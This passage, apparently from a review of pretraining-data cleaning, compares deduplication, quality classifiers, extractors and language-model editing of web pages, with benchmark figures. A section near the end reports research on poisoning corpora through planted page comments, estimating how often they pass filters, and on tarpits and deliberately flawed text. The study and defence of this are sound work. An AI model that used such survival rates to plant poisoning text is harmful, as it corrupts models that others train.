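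The RefinedWeb pipeline also looks for identical strings of at least 50 tokens, to catch passages repeated in pages that don't match as a whole. MinHash leaves one copy of a duplicated page, but this step deletes every copy of the string. Published examples of these strings include advice on measuring your feet for shoes and care instructions for a dog's bandana. Cutting out a string can leave half a sentence behind. The team also tried dropping the whole page, and keeping the string without training on it. Neither alternative significantly changed benchmark scores. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025) found in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* that adding a substring step to exact and MinHash deduplication raised a one-billion-parameter model's average score from 48.2% to 49.2%. But most menus and notices are too short to meet RefinedWeb's 50-token minimum.

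### Removing repeated lines

Comparing single lines avoids the length problem. According to Kim and colleagues, Meta's developers split all the lines in the corpus into random buckets and removed lines that recurred within a bucket when they prepared the data for Llama 3, a family of models released in 2024. Using fewer buckets catches more repeats, but each bucket then takes more computing resources to process.

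Llama 3's developers noted that removing repeated text loses good text too. A program that counts copies can't tell a cookie notice from a proverb, a standard definition or a much-quoted line of verse.

Kim and colleagues instead group the pages by website and remove repeated lines within each site. This takes less computation and suits templates, which repeat the same text across a site's pages. Suppose a site has 50 pages with the same notice, and a program scatters their lines at random over 100 buckets. If it keeps one copy per bucket, about 40 of the 50 notices survive, because most are alone in their bucket. If all the site's pages are in one group, only one notice survives. Grouping by site is also less likely to remove good text, since a proverb that thousands of sites quote may appear only once on each.

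For the Courier, this would remove lines 1, 2, 3 and 15 from nearly every page, whatever their wording. The teaser in line 13 would probably go too, because other stories from the same week would carry it. Unless the program ignored digits, the share links would stay, because their count changes from page to page. The headline might also be removed, because the paper's front page probably repeats it.

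In the $353 run, line deduplication took an hour and cost $86. Kim and colleagues have not trained a model on the resulting text, so the case for grouping by site depends on its logic and price.

### When deduplication made the text worse

The most serious objection to strict deduplication comes from the FineWeb team, who had expected that more deduplication would always help. They first removed near-copies across all 96 crawls in their collection, working from newest to oldest and comparing each crawl with all those already processed. This removed as much as 90% of the text in the oldest crawls and left 4 trillion of about 36 trillion tokens. A model trained on 350 billion of the remaining tokens scored hardly better than one trained on data with no deduplication, and far below one trained on RefinedWeb.

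To find out why, Penedo and colleagues looked at a single crawl from 2013. Global deduplication had kept about 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. They deduplicated the removed text on its own, which left 171 billion tokens, then trained one model on those tokens and another on the kept text. The model trained on the removed text did better. When they read samples, they found more advertisements, keyword lists and bad formatting in the kept text.

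The likely reason is that good pages stay online. A useful article turns up in crawl after crawl, so the program finds a newer copy and deletes the old one. A page of shuffled keywords that disappeared within months has no newer copy, so the program keeps it. Deduplicating across crawls therefore raises the share of junk in the older ones.

The remedy was to deduplicate each crawl separately. That left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on a sample of them matched RefinedWeb. The team then tried four lighter kinds of global deduplication on top:

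| What the program kept | Tokens removed | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| One page per web address | 71.5% | 5.6 trillion |
| One copy of every line | 77.8% | 4.4 trillion |
| One copy of every line of ten or more words, and only pages with at least three sentences left | 85% | 2.9 trillion |
| One copy of every three-line passage, with all digits treated as 0 | 80.9% | 3.7 trillion |

All four made the models worse. This is evidence against deleting every repeated line in a corpus. It is weaker evidence against deleting lines that recur within one site, because the team did not test that and such lines are much more likely to be part of a template.

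Penedo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from clusters of hundreds of thousands of pages, and that removing duplicates from clusters of fewer than about a hundred can do harm. The clusters of script warnings and cookie notices in RefinedWeb were in the larger group. If Penedo and colleagues are right, strict removal is still justified for the most common leftover text, but repetition alone is a poor sign that text is worthless.

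The team also used the failed version, the 2013 crawl as deduplicated globally, as a sample of bad text. They compared it on more than 50 statistics with a sample of better text, the same crawl deduplicated on its own, and derived three new rules for removing pages. A page is removed if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together the rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. The bridge story would pass all three with its residue in place, since a third of its lines end in punctuation, none is repeated and only the image hash is shorter than 30 characters.

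Penedo and colleagues point out that these experiments may understate the harm of repeated pages in a run that uses the whole corpus, because their comparisons used only 350 billion tokens. To show the effect of sample size, they simulated 100 identical crawls of 200 billion tokens each. In a random sample of one billion tokens, almost every document appeared only once, although the full set held 100 copies of it. In a sample of one trillion, most documents had repeats, in some cases up to 16.

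Other corpus builders still deduplicate globally. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) argues for this because deduplicating each source separately can't remove the overlap between sources, which can be large for web text. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends FineWeb to other languages, deduplicates across all crawls in a language but records how many pages were in each cluster of duplicates. It later uses those counts as a rough sign of quality to decide which documents to repeat in training, without having to store the copies. This step helped even in languages where deduplication had helped little or not at all.

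### Quality classifiers

A classifier can pick up signs of poor text that nobody has written a rule for. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, describes an early example. GPT-3's developers trained a simple statistical model to distinguish raw Common Crawl text from curated text, such as Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. They then favoured pages that looked more like the curated text, which lowered the language model's loss on a range of other texts.

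To build FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. They trained a much smaller model to imitate those scores and ran it over all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, which took 6,000 H100 GPU-hours. Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens. A 1.71-billion-parameter model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. A model of the same size trained on FineWeb scored 33% and 46%. A strong argument for strict filtering is that it can reduce the computation needed for training. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on Matrix, the next-best corpus on that test, needed about 300 billion.

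The DCLM classifier uses fastText, a method fast enough to run on ordinary processors. Its examples of good text are OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions with answers, and posts from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Gowtham and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting corpus scored 64% on MMLU, 6.6 points more than the earlier open model MAP-Neo, with 40% less computation. In their tests with one-billion-parameter models, a classifier trained on those two sources averaged 51.4%, and one based on scores from a Llama model averaged 51.3%. A method that favours pages resembling benchmark questions had the highest average, 53.8%, but this preference gives it an obvious advantage on benchmarks.

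Supporters of strict cleaning disagree about classifiers. The developers of Gopher and RefinedWeb both avoided them because a classifier trained to prefer Wikipedia may learn to reject dialects and the writing of some groups. FineWeb-Edu has a narrower range of topics than FineWeb, with less about business, entertainment and travel. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu had a perplexity of 18.3 on ordinary Common Crawl text, against 14.5 for the FineWeb model, though it did better on academic papers.

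Classifiers do little about residue in good pages, because they give each page a single score and delete nothing inside it. Under the FineWeb-Edu instructions, a page can earn its first point despite advertisements and its third despite "some extraneous information", and three points are enough to keep it. fastText averages over the words on a page, so the effect of a notice depends on the length of the text around it. A 20-word cookie notice is 2% of a 1,000-word essay and 12% of the bridge story. The essay will probably stay in the corpus with its notice, but a notice could cause the classifier to reject a short news item.

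## The case for keeping more of each page

Other developers worry more about losing good text than about leaving in a little residue, because they see good web text as finite and think every strict cleaning step discards some of it. On the bridge story, jusText returns nothing. A looser extractor might return the headline and three paragraphs with the cookie notice attached, which is 65 useful words and 11 useless ones, and these developers would prefer that result.

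Strict cleaning left the RefinedWeb team about five trillion tokens, far fewer than recent open models train on. Members of Hugging Face's FineWeb team say in *FinePDFs* that they had "effectively exhausted" Common Crawl's HTML archives, so they turned to its PDF files for another three trillion tokens.

*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) argues that strict filtering leaves too little unique text for long training runs. The classifiers behind DCLM and FineWeb-Edu discard about 90% of the data, and about 80% of what they keep is near-duplicates. That leaves roughly 1 trillion unique tokens in DCLM and 0.2 trillion in FineWeb-Edu. A 15-trillion-token run on DCLM alone would repeat each unique text about 15 times, and earlier research found that repeated text loses value after about four passes. A developer can use only the best pages for a short run without running out, but in a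 long run the alternative to a slightly messy page is often one the model has already seen several times.

### Why Nemotron-CC uses jusText

Nemotron-CC, a corpus built by Su and colleagues at NVIDIA, contains 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 4.4 trillion are original web text and the rest are synthetic. To choose an extractor, the team ran jusText and trafilatura on 13 Common Crawl snapshots. They read samples from both, which looked about equally good, so they compared token yield, the number of tokens left at the end of the pipeline. They counted a token as high-quality if the FineWeb-Edu classifier gave its page a score of at least 3.

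They also measured the effect of the usual filters, which were the C4 and Gopher rules plus a filter that removes text with high perplexity under a small model trained on Wikipedia and books. They then trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each.

| Extractor and filters | All tokens | High-quality tokens | MMLU | Average of nine other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trafilatura, filtered | 994 billion | 80 billion | 55.4 | 60.6 |
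| jusText, filtered | 1,380 billion | 104 billion | 54.1 | 60.9 |
| jusText, unfiltered | 1,804 billion | 127 billion | 55.5 | 60.3 |

Switching to jusText raised the number of high-quality tokens by 28.6%. Dropping the filters as well brought the gain to 57.4%, because the filters had removed 18.1% of the high-quality tokens. The share of high-quality tokens was slightly lower in the unfiltered text, at 7.0% instead of 7.5%. Su and colleagues accepted this because they later sorted pages by quality and chose how much of each kind to use. They ended up applying the filters only to pages with low quality scores. A model trained that way scored 57.5 on MMLU and 60.6 on the other tasks.

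Keeping more text did no visible harm to these scores, but a trillion-token run is too short to show much benefit, because it doesn't use up even the smallest of the three datasets. Su and colleagues also trained one model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC. It averaged 64.7 over ten tasks, compared with 64.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. But Nemotron-CC also uses new classifiers and includes a lot of synthetic text, so the choice of extractor may have contributed little to that result.

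jusText is a strange choice for people who want to keep more of each page, since it drops most tables and many short paragraphs. A token count doesn't reveal what kind of text is missing.

### Combining three extractors

Li and colleagues tested whether a pipeline needs to use only one extractor. They took the raw pages behind three sizes of the DCLM dataset and extracted the text of every page three times, once each with resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText. They then ran each set of texts separately through DCLM's filters, deduplication and quality classifier, which kept roughly the top 11% of documents, and combined the surviving pages. If more than one version of a page had survived, they kept one, either at random or in a fixed order of preference (resiliparse, then trafilatura, then jusText).

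In the combined set, 61% of pages had survived with only one of the three extractors. Some websites depended heavily on a single extractor. Among domains with at least 50 surviving pages, 26.7% got at least 60% of those pages from one extractor, and 7.6% got at least 80%.

The overlap is small partly because filters run on the extracted text, not the full page. The bridge story, for example, would fail any minimum length filter after jusText but could pass after a looser extractor.

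When a classifier keeps only the top 11%, many pages are close to the cut-off, and a few extra or missing words could move them across it. The 61% therefore doesn't mean that two of the three extractors failed on most pages. Deduplication could also exaggerate the difference. If two sites carry the same article, one run may keep the first copy and another run the second, so the same text counts as two different pages. Li and colleagues checked for this by deduplicating the combined set again, which removed only 7 to 8% of the tokens, so these duplicates probably explain only a small part of the 61%.

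The largest experiment used models with 7 billion parameters, trained on 276 billion tokens. Li and colleagues multiply Core scores by 100. The combined sets below use the fixed order of preference.

| Extractors and classifier cut-off | Token yield | Core | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| resiliparse, top 11% | 386 billion | 47.4 | 52.9 |
| resiliparse, top 18% | 650 billion | 47.1 | 47.4 |
| All three, top 11% | 565 billion | 47.9 | 51.4 |
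| All three, top 11% for resiliparse and top 15% for the others | 662 billion | 47.6 | 50.8 |

Combining the extractors at the same cut-off raised the yield by 46%. Li and colleagues also had to accept lower-scoring pages from trafilatura and jusText to reach the headline figure of 71%. The gain was still 58% after the second round of deduplication.

All four datasets were larger than the 276 billion tokens used for training, so no model had to be trained on repeated text, and a higher yield couldn't help. The experiment therefore tests whether the additional pages are worse than the original ones. They were no worse on Core. On MMLU, the largest combined set scored about two points lower than strict resiliparse, but getting a similar number of tokens from resiliparse alone lowered the score by more than five points. A developer who needs more text seems better off adding extractors than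 accepting much weaker pages from one.

Small differences in these scores mean little. Li and colleagues trained a model with about one billion parameters three times on text from each of two extractors. The scores were 28.5, 27.5 and 28.8 with resiliparse, and 29.6, 27.7 and 28.5 with trafilatura. Trafilatura led by 1.1 points in the first runs but by only 0.3 on average. Li and colleagues didn't have the computing power to repeat the larger runs in the same way. Noise may also explain why the second deduplication lowered one combined set's score by 1.8 points and raised another's by 2.8.

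Yu and colleagues also found little difference between extractors on general benchmarks. They applied RefinedWeb's rules to text from the same three extractors and from Dripper. The 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on the resulting text had Core scores within 0.003 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1.

### When text is scarce

The argument for a higher yield applies to training runs that would otherwise repeat text, so Li and colleagues simulated a shortage. They trained one-billion-parameter models on about 144 billion tokens, five times the usual amount for that size, drawn from smaller and smaller pools of text. The last two columns of the table are for the largest combined set.

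| Share of the dataset used | Passes, resiliparse | Core, resiliparse | Passes, all three | Core, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.6 | 33.9 | 2.1 | 33.8 |
| Half | 7.2 | 32.7 | 4.2 | 34.3 |
| A third | 11.2 | 33.1 | 6.3 | 33.8 |
| A quarter | 15.0 | 30.8 | 8.7 | 33.5 |

With the full dataset, the additional pages made no difference. With a quarter of it, they raised the score by 2.7 points, well above the variation between repeated runs. The results in between are less regular, and the resiliparse model scored higher with a third of the data than with half, so it is unclear exactly where yield starts to matter.

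Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern for rule filters. They started with 18 million pages, which resiliparse extracted into 17.7 billion tokens. FineWeb's rules kept 5.2 billion tokens and C4's kept 5.1 billion. A 400-million-parameter model trained on 8.2 billion tokens scored 0.133 with the unfiltered text, 0.137 with C4's rules and 0.147 with FineWeb's. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on 55.9 billion tokens scored 0.280 with the unfiltered text, 0.241 with C4's rules and 0.279 with FineWeb's. The larger model went through the C4 text about 11 times but the unfiltered text only about three times, and the extra repetition probably cancelled out the benefit of cleaner pages.

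Developers still have reason to filter. The larger model scored 0.301 when trained on the 7.0 billion tokens that RefinedWeb's rules left, better than when trained on the unfiltered text. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues cleaned the same pages with a language model that first removes menus, footers and other boilerplate. When they skipped that step and left the boilerplate on every page they kept, the number of unique tokens nearly doubled, from 7.4 to 14.1 billion, but the Core score of a 1.4-billion-parameter model fell from 0.273 to 0.228. The case for tolerating residue therefore applies only to the small amounts that a reasonable extractor misses.

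### Tables and code

General benchmarks contain few tables and little code, so they can fail to show the damage when an extractor drops either. Li and colleagues tested tables and code directly.

For tables, Li and colleagues first selected pages without using any of the three extractors, to avoid favouring one. Each page had to contain a table with a header, a reasonable number of rows and columns, and the same number of cells in every row. A small classifier then removed pages whose tables resembled product lists, forum indexes or weather forecasts and kept those whose tables resembled ones on Wikipedia or government sites. They extracted the selected pages once with each extractor and mixed each version with ordinary DCLM text, at 20% tables and 80% DCLM.

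On WikiTableQuestions, a benchmark of questions about tables, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on resiliparse's text scored 11.9, against 3.7 for trafilatura and 1.6 for jusText. A model trained on twice as many tokens with none of the table pages scored 1.1, so jusText's version of those pages was almost useless for this purpose.

The extracted text explains much of this. jusText drops most tables, and trafilatura converts them to Markdown but sometimes loses what was in the cells. Resiliparse writes out each row with spaces between the cells, which sometimes runs two columns together but keeps most of the content. The benchmark presented tables in seven formats, and the model trained on resiliparse text did best in all of them, so its advantage didn't come only from a familiar layout. Li and colleagues couldn't rule out other causes, such as differences in the text around the tables.

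In Foley's tests, resiliparse left far more boilerplate in the text than trafilatura did. But on these pages, a developer who chose trafilatura's cleaner text would have lost most of the benefit of the tables.

The same pages could also improve an existing model. DCLM's 7-billion-parameter model scored 5.0 on WikiTableQuestions, while Llama 3 8B scored 29.3, although the two were about equal on general benchmarks. Li and colleagues repeated the last stage of the DCLM model's training with the resiliparse tables mixed in, which raised its WikiTableQuestions score to 22.7 but lowered its Core score from 56.0 to 53.7. Averaging the weights of the new and old models produced a model that scored 55.7 on Core and 22.4 on WikiTableQuestions.

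The code experiment had a similar design but a less clear result. Li and colleagues used a classifier to find pages with real code blocks, such as tutorials and forum answers. These pages made up a quarter of the training mix, and another quarter was source code from software repositories. They tested the models in five programming languages on HumanEval, in which a model completes a function from its first line and a description. The scores below are the average percentage of attempts that worked.

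| Version of the code pages | Last 200 billion tokens of training | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| resiliparse | 25.0 | 18.1 |
| trafilatura | 24.0 | 18.6 |
| jusText | 21.4 | 16.1 |
| No code pages | 22.5 | 18.9 |

jusText often drops code blocks, and its version of the pages did worse than leaving them out. The other two versions helped when Li and colleagues added them late in training, but not when they trained a model from scratch. They suggest that a model needs to learn from plain source code before it can benefit from code mixed with explanations.

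Trafilatura sometimes removes line breaks and indentation from code. Li and colleagues suggest that resiliparse's better spacing may explain its small lead late in training, but their Python results don't support this. Python depends on indentation more than the other four languages do, yet trafilatura's version scored higher than resiliparse's in both set-ups (28.0 to 26.7 and 23.2 to 20.5).

If one extractor is best for tables and the choice hardly matters for prose, a pipeline could choose an extractor for each page. Li and colleagues didn't try this, but *PACE* (2026) introduces a system that learns separate extraction settings for each publisher.

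### Text that outsiders put on a page

The main objection to permissive extraction is that it also keeps text from people who don't run the site. Some of them may plant text to change the behaviour of models trained on it, which is called *poisoning*. Earlier research found that a few hundred documents can be enough. Comment sections are an obvious place to look for such text, because many different sites have them and extractors often keep them.

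Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much of this text would get through. They worked only with stored pages from Common Crawl and replaced real comments in their copies with test comments, so they posted nothing on live sites. They then ran the pages through resiliparse and the *Olmo 3* filters. The estimate has three steps:

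1. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages.
2. Resiliparse kept the test comment in 71.9% of cases.
3. Of those pages, 5.5% passed all the filters. The rule filters passed 28.8%, the language filters passed 40.4% of the remainder, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left after that.

The overall probability is

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or about 0.13% of crawled pages. Pages with their original comments passed the filters slightly more often, at 7.2%, so the filters did little to single out the planted text. They judge a page as a whole, and one short comment rarely changes the result.

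Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in the *Olmo 3* corpus, which is 0.067%. The comparison is loose, because the first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second is a share of a corpus. The 0.13% is also closer to an upper limit than a prediction, because reaching it would require someone to have posted on every page with comments. Fewer than a quarter of those pages accept comments without an account, and many sites have spam protection that isn't visible in the stored copies.

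Most of the protection comes from the filters, since resiliparse keeps nearly three-quarters of the comments. A stricter extractor would presumably keep fewer, though Graf and colleagues tested only this one. Combining extractors might weaken this protection, because a page that fails with one extractor could pass with another. But dropping every comment would leave most forum pages empty.

Advertisements were not a problem in the Common Crawl pages that Graf and colleagues studied. They looked at programmatic advertisements, which ad networks sell automatically and insert when a page loads, and found about 1.06 million advertising slots but no text advertisements. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty because Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run the scripts that fill them.

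They then loaded 10,000 of the pages in a real browser, as some other crawlers do. About three-quarters of the slots now held an advertisement, but in a separate frame whose text isn't part of the page. Another 5.6% added text to the page, but it was ordinary residue and none of it came from an advertiser. Two-thirds of it was filler links from Google and the rest was stray JavaScript. The study didn't cover sponsored articles or advertisements that a site's owner places by hand.

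Graf and colleagues suggest several defences that would let a developer keep comments:

- An extractor could mark comments as separate from the main text, so that a pipeline can drop them or filter them more strictly.
- A pipeline could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account.
- It could compare a page with earlier captures and treat newly added comments as riskier.
- Site owners could require an account, limit how often people can post and remove repetitive comments.

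Having a language model rewrite each page is a weaker defence. In tests, it removed about 99% of planted gibberish but left 65% of planted claims about companies and products.

### Pages made to waste a crawler's time

Some website owners now send AI crawlers text meant to harm them. A *tarpit* leads a crawler through an endless series of generated pages to use up its time. Other services supply text and code with deliberate errors, in the hope that a model will learn from them. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of such tools into public data.

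A search of Common Crawl's six crawls from January to June 2026 found 564 different tarpit documents from three sites, all run by the developers of the tarpit tools. A search of more than 443 million FineWeb documents, from two 2025 crawls, found one tarpit page. This text reaches training corpora, but the searches found very little of it.

Zhang and colleagues also collected or generated samples of the tools' output and ran them through copies of three cleaning pipelines. The percentages are the shares of documents that the pipelines kept.

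| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text with deliberate errors | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Tarpit pages generated from web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The text with errors survived more often than ordinary crawled pages in two of the three pipelines, partly because most of the crawled pages weren't in English. Most of the flawed text looked like technical documentation. Gopher's limit on words without letters caused nearly all the removals, and it removed real documentation at an even higher rate. Code with deliberate errors survived a separate code-cleaning pipeline 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for real code from GitHub. Three people checked a sample of the flawed text and code by hand and found errors in 68% of the documents.

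Stricter extraction would do little about this, because the false text is the main content of its page. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking where text comes from, for example against the addresses that people publish when they announce these tools. They also recommend checking the content, such as whether the functions a program calls exist.

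## The case for editing pages with language models

A page-level rule can only keep the bridge story with its cookie notice or discard both. People who favour editing would instead use a language model to remove only the text that doesn't belong on each page. To show how imprecise page-level rules are, Yu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, label 5,000 pages. Depending on the rule, the model labelled 31 to 65% of the dropped pages as worth keeping.

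A language model, unlike a hand-written line rule, can recognise a cookie notice whose wording nobody has listed. To reduce computation, most systems that edit pages this way use a small model trained to reproduce a large model's outputs, as Dripper and the FineWeb-Edu classifier do.

### Labelling single lines

Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025), in *FinerWeb-10BT*, tried this on FineWeb, whose text had already been extracted with trafilatura and filtered with a set of page rules. They gave 20,000 pages to GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model, in batches of up to 15 consecutive lines. The model labelled each line "Clean" or described what was wrong with it. It could reuse an earlier description or write a new one, and it produced 547 distinct descriptions for 328,472 lines. The researchers replaced rare descriptions with "Clean", as well as descriptions that had mostly been applied to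 good lines. A second model then sorted the remaining descriptions into eight groups, and the researchers corrected the grouping by hand.

| Kind of line | Share of lines |
|---|---|
| Clean | 86.2% |
| Formatting, style and errors | 4.0% |
| Bibliographic references | 2.7% |
| Promotion and spam | 2.2% |
| Contact details and identification | 1.2% |
| Navigation and interface | 1.0% |
| Technical specifications and metadata | 1.0% |
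| Legal and administrative text | 0.9% |
| Offensive content | 0.7% |

About 14% of the lines counted as low quality, but many of them aren't leftover web page text. Clumsy sentences and reference lists are usually the author's own work. Navigation and legal text, the groups closest to boilerplate, make up 1.9% of the lines and probably a smaller share of the words, because these lines tend to be short. This gives a rough idea of how much boilerplate remains in a well-cleaned corpus.

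Two people checked the model's labels on 726 lines. Their agreement with the model on whether a line was clean averaged 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They reviewed the model's labels instead of labeling the lines from scratch, which may have raised the figure.

Henriksson and colleagues then trained a small classifier on the labels. It classifies each line alone, whereas GPT-4o mini was also given the neighbouring lines. On lines held back from training, it chose the same category as GPT-4o mini 81% of the time. That is a weak result if those lines had the same mix of categories as the table, because labelling every line clean would have matched GPT-4o mini 86% of the time.

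Even so, models trained on the filtered text did slightly better. The classifier scored every line in a 10-billion-token sample from 0 to 1. Removing lines below 0.5 cut the data by 8%, and removing lines below 0.9 cut it by 25%. Henriksson and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, five times on each version and tested it on HellaSwag. In runs of 19,000 steps, both groups of models trained on filtered data reached the unfiltered group's best score about 6,000 steps earlier. Both groups finished at 0.31, where guessing gives 0.25. The researchers report a final gain of 0.1 points but don't give the scale. Because they used one benchmark and a very small model, the results show little more than that line filtering is worth testing on larger models.

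### Edit programs

Line 9 of the bridge story contains both a useful sentence about the bus and the 203 likes, but a line filter has to keep or delete the whole line. *Programming Every Example* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a finer method called ProX. A small model reads the page and writes a program of edits, which ordinary code then carries out. The program is much shorter than the page, so the model has little to generate. A person can also check afterwards exactly what changed.

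ProX first uses a model to decide whether to keep or drop a page. Another model then reads the page in pieces and can remove a range of lines, replace one string with another, or leave the piece alone. Llama 3 models wrote example programs for these operations, and models with as few as 0.3 billion parameters learned to write similar ones.

Models with 750 million parameters, trained on about 26 billion tokens, averaged 42.1% over ten benchmarks with the original text and 42.8% with FineWeb's rules, the best of the rule sets. ProX's decisions about which pages to keep raised the average to 43.5%, and its edits raised it to 44.6%. More than half of the gain over the original text came from dropping whole pages, which rules and classifiers already do. ProX also discarded about three-quarters of the tokens.

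Running ProX on this data took as much computation as training the same model on another 12 billion tokens. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the equivalent was 5 billion tokens, because editing takes the same amount of computation whatever the size of the model being trained, while training on each token takes more for a larger model. At that size, a model trained on edited text matched one trained on the original text using 58% as much total computation, including the editing. Editing is therefore more worthwhile for larger models.

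In *RefineX*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that ProX's weak point was its example programs, because the large model that wrote them had to both decide what to change and express the change as code, and it made mistakes. They instead had Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model, write out a clean version of each page. A program then found the smallest set of insertions, deletions and replacements that would turn the original into the clean version, and kept only the deletions. A 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on these examples can only delete text, so it can't add anything false.

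A 750-million-parameter model averaged 41.6% when trained on the original text, 42.4% when trained on text edited by ProX and 42.9% when trained on text edited by RefineX. When ProX's page filter ran first, the scores were 42.0%, 43.5% and 44.7%.

The objection to deletion alone is that it can leave broken text, because a correction often requires an insertion too. Bi and colleagues themselves found some evidence of this when they used an automatic scorer to rate pages of middling quality before and after cleaning. The large model's full edits made 3.4% of these pages worse, while its deletions alone made 8.0% worse. RefineX made only 4.6% worse, probably because its developers had removed training examples with long insertions or replacements.

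Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *UltraX*, therefore added insertion. Their 0.6-billion-parameter model can use five operations:

- `keep_all()` leaves the page as it is.
- `remove_all()` deletes the page.
- `remove_lines(start, end)` deletes a range of lines.
- `replace_str(line, old, new)` changes a string within a line.
- `add_line(position, order, text)` inserts a new line.

For the bridge story, a program that follows UltraX's cleaning instructions might look like this:

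```
remove_lines(1, 3)
replace_str(5, ', 3 min read', '')
replace_str(9, ' 12 replies 48 reposts 203 likes', '')
remove_lines(11, 11)
replace_str(12, '2 comments. ', '')
remove_lines(13, 15)
```

The edits keep the headline, byline, caption, three paragraphs, the bus company's sentence and the reader's comment. They remove the menu, notices, counts, teaser and image hash. RefineX could make the same edits, because every replacement here only deletes text. If the teaser in line 13 stayed, UltraX could change "townâ€™s" to "town's", while RefineX could only delete the odd characters and leave "towns". UltraX could also move the headline to its own line if an extractor had run it into the first paragraph.

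Zhao and colleagues tested UltraX on five corpora, training models of about one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. UltraX raised the average benchmark score by 0.7 to 1.1 points on every corpus. ProX's line and string edits, without its page filter, changed it by -0.2 to +0.5 points.

Insertion probably explains little of this. UltraX inserted a line on only about 0.6% of FineWeb pages, and the cleaning instructions for FineWeb had forbidden adding words. Zhao and colleagues didn't test UltraX with insertion alone switched off. They did test other subsets of the operations on FineWeb, where the original text scored 45.1:

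| Operations allowed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Keep or remove the whole page | 45.2 |
| The same, plus removing and adding lines | 45.4 |
| Keep or remove the whole page, plus replacing strings | 44.9 |
| All five | 46.1 |

Nearly all the gain appears only when every operation is available. But the researchers tested the smaller sets of operations by deleting the other operations from complete programs. This could leave edits half-finished, so the table may understate how well a simpler editor would do.

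These systems also define noise differently. UltraX's instructions for FineWeb are to keep bibliographies and citations, which are the second-largest group of low-quality lines in Henriksson and colleagues' table. An editing model still depends on someone's definition of good text, even if it is now in a prompt instead of a rule.

### Rewriting whole pages

Some researchers go further and have a model rewrite the whole page. *Rephrasing the Web* (2024) paraphrases pages in set styles, such as questions and answers, and mixes the results with the original text. ReWire, the method from *Recycling the Web* (2025), prompts a model to expand a page's main points as it rewrites them. Unlike deletion, rewriting can repair a broken table or a garbled explanation, so it could make use of pages that a filter would throw away.

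One objection is that editing takes a lot of compute, because the model has to generate about as much text as it reads. Bi and colleagues used about 12,480 GPU-hours to clean nearly 5 million pages with Qwen2.5-72B. At that rate, the 2.20 billion pages of the November 2026 crawl would take about 5.5 million GPU-hours, though a smaller model would need far fewer.

The model may also make things up. Although it was instructed only to delete text, Qwen2.5-72B added between 5.5 and 19.3 words per 1,000 tokens that were not in the original. ProX added at most 0.32 and RefineX none. Some of the new words may be harmless, such as corrected spellings.

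Critics also worry that one model's prose will replace the variety of the web. In *DataOrchestra*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two rewriting methods, ReWire and RePro, each with a 4-billion-parameter rewriter. RePro uses reinforcement learning to train its rewriter to stay faithful to the source. The scores below are for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 30 billion tokens. The last row is for Huang and colleagues' own system.

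| Training text | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | Average of 11 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.7 | 27.8 | 52.6 | 44.8 |
| C4, Gopher and FineWeb rules | 30.4 | 29.4 | 56.2 | 45.4 |
| ProX | 30.6 | 29.3 | 55.7 | 45.7 |
| RePro | 30.7 | 27.5 | 47.4 | 43.3 |
| ReWire | 31.6 | 32.1 | 46.3 | 45.0 |
| DataOrchestra | 32.2 | 34.0 | 56.0 | 47.7 |

ReWire did better than the original text on the exam questions of MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but both rewriting methods lost at least five points on HellaSwag. Huang and colleagues suggest that rewriting makes the language less varied and interrupts the natural flow of reasoning in the original. That explanation would fit the scores, but the researchers did not measure variety directly.

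The researchers checked for mistakes by having a large model compare a sample of 700,000 documents before and after rewriting. ReWire lost information and added false statements more often than RePro. ReWire still scored higher on the knowledge tests, so a good benchmark score doesn't guarantee that the rewritten text is accurate.

Supporters of rewriting can fairly reply that nobody proposed training on rewritten text alone. The original versions of ReWire and RePro both mix it with ordinary web text. Huang and colleagues tested this with 0.5-billion-parameter models, using equal amounts of rewritten and original text. When they used DCLM's classifier to choose the best text of each kind, ReWire and RePro both beat the original text and ProX. When they chose text at random, the results were less reliable, and ReWire did about as well as the original text or worse.

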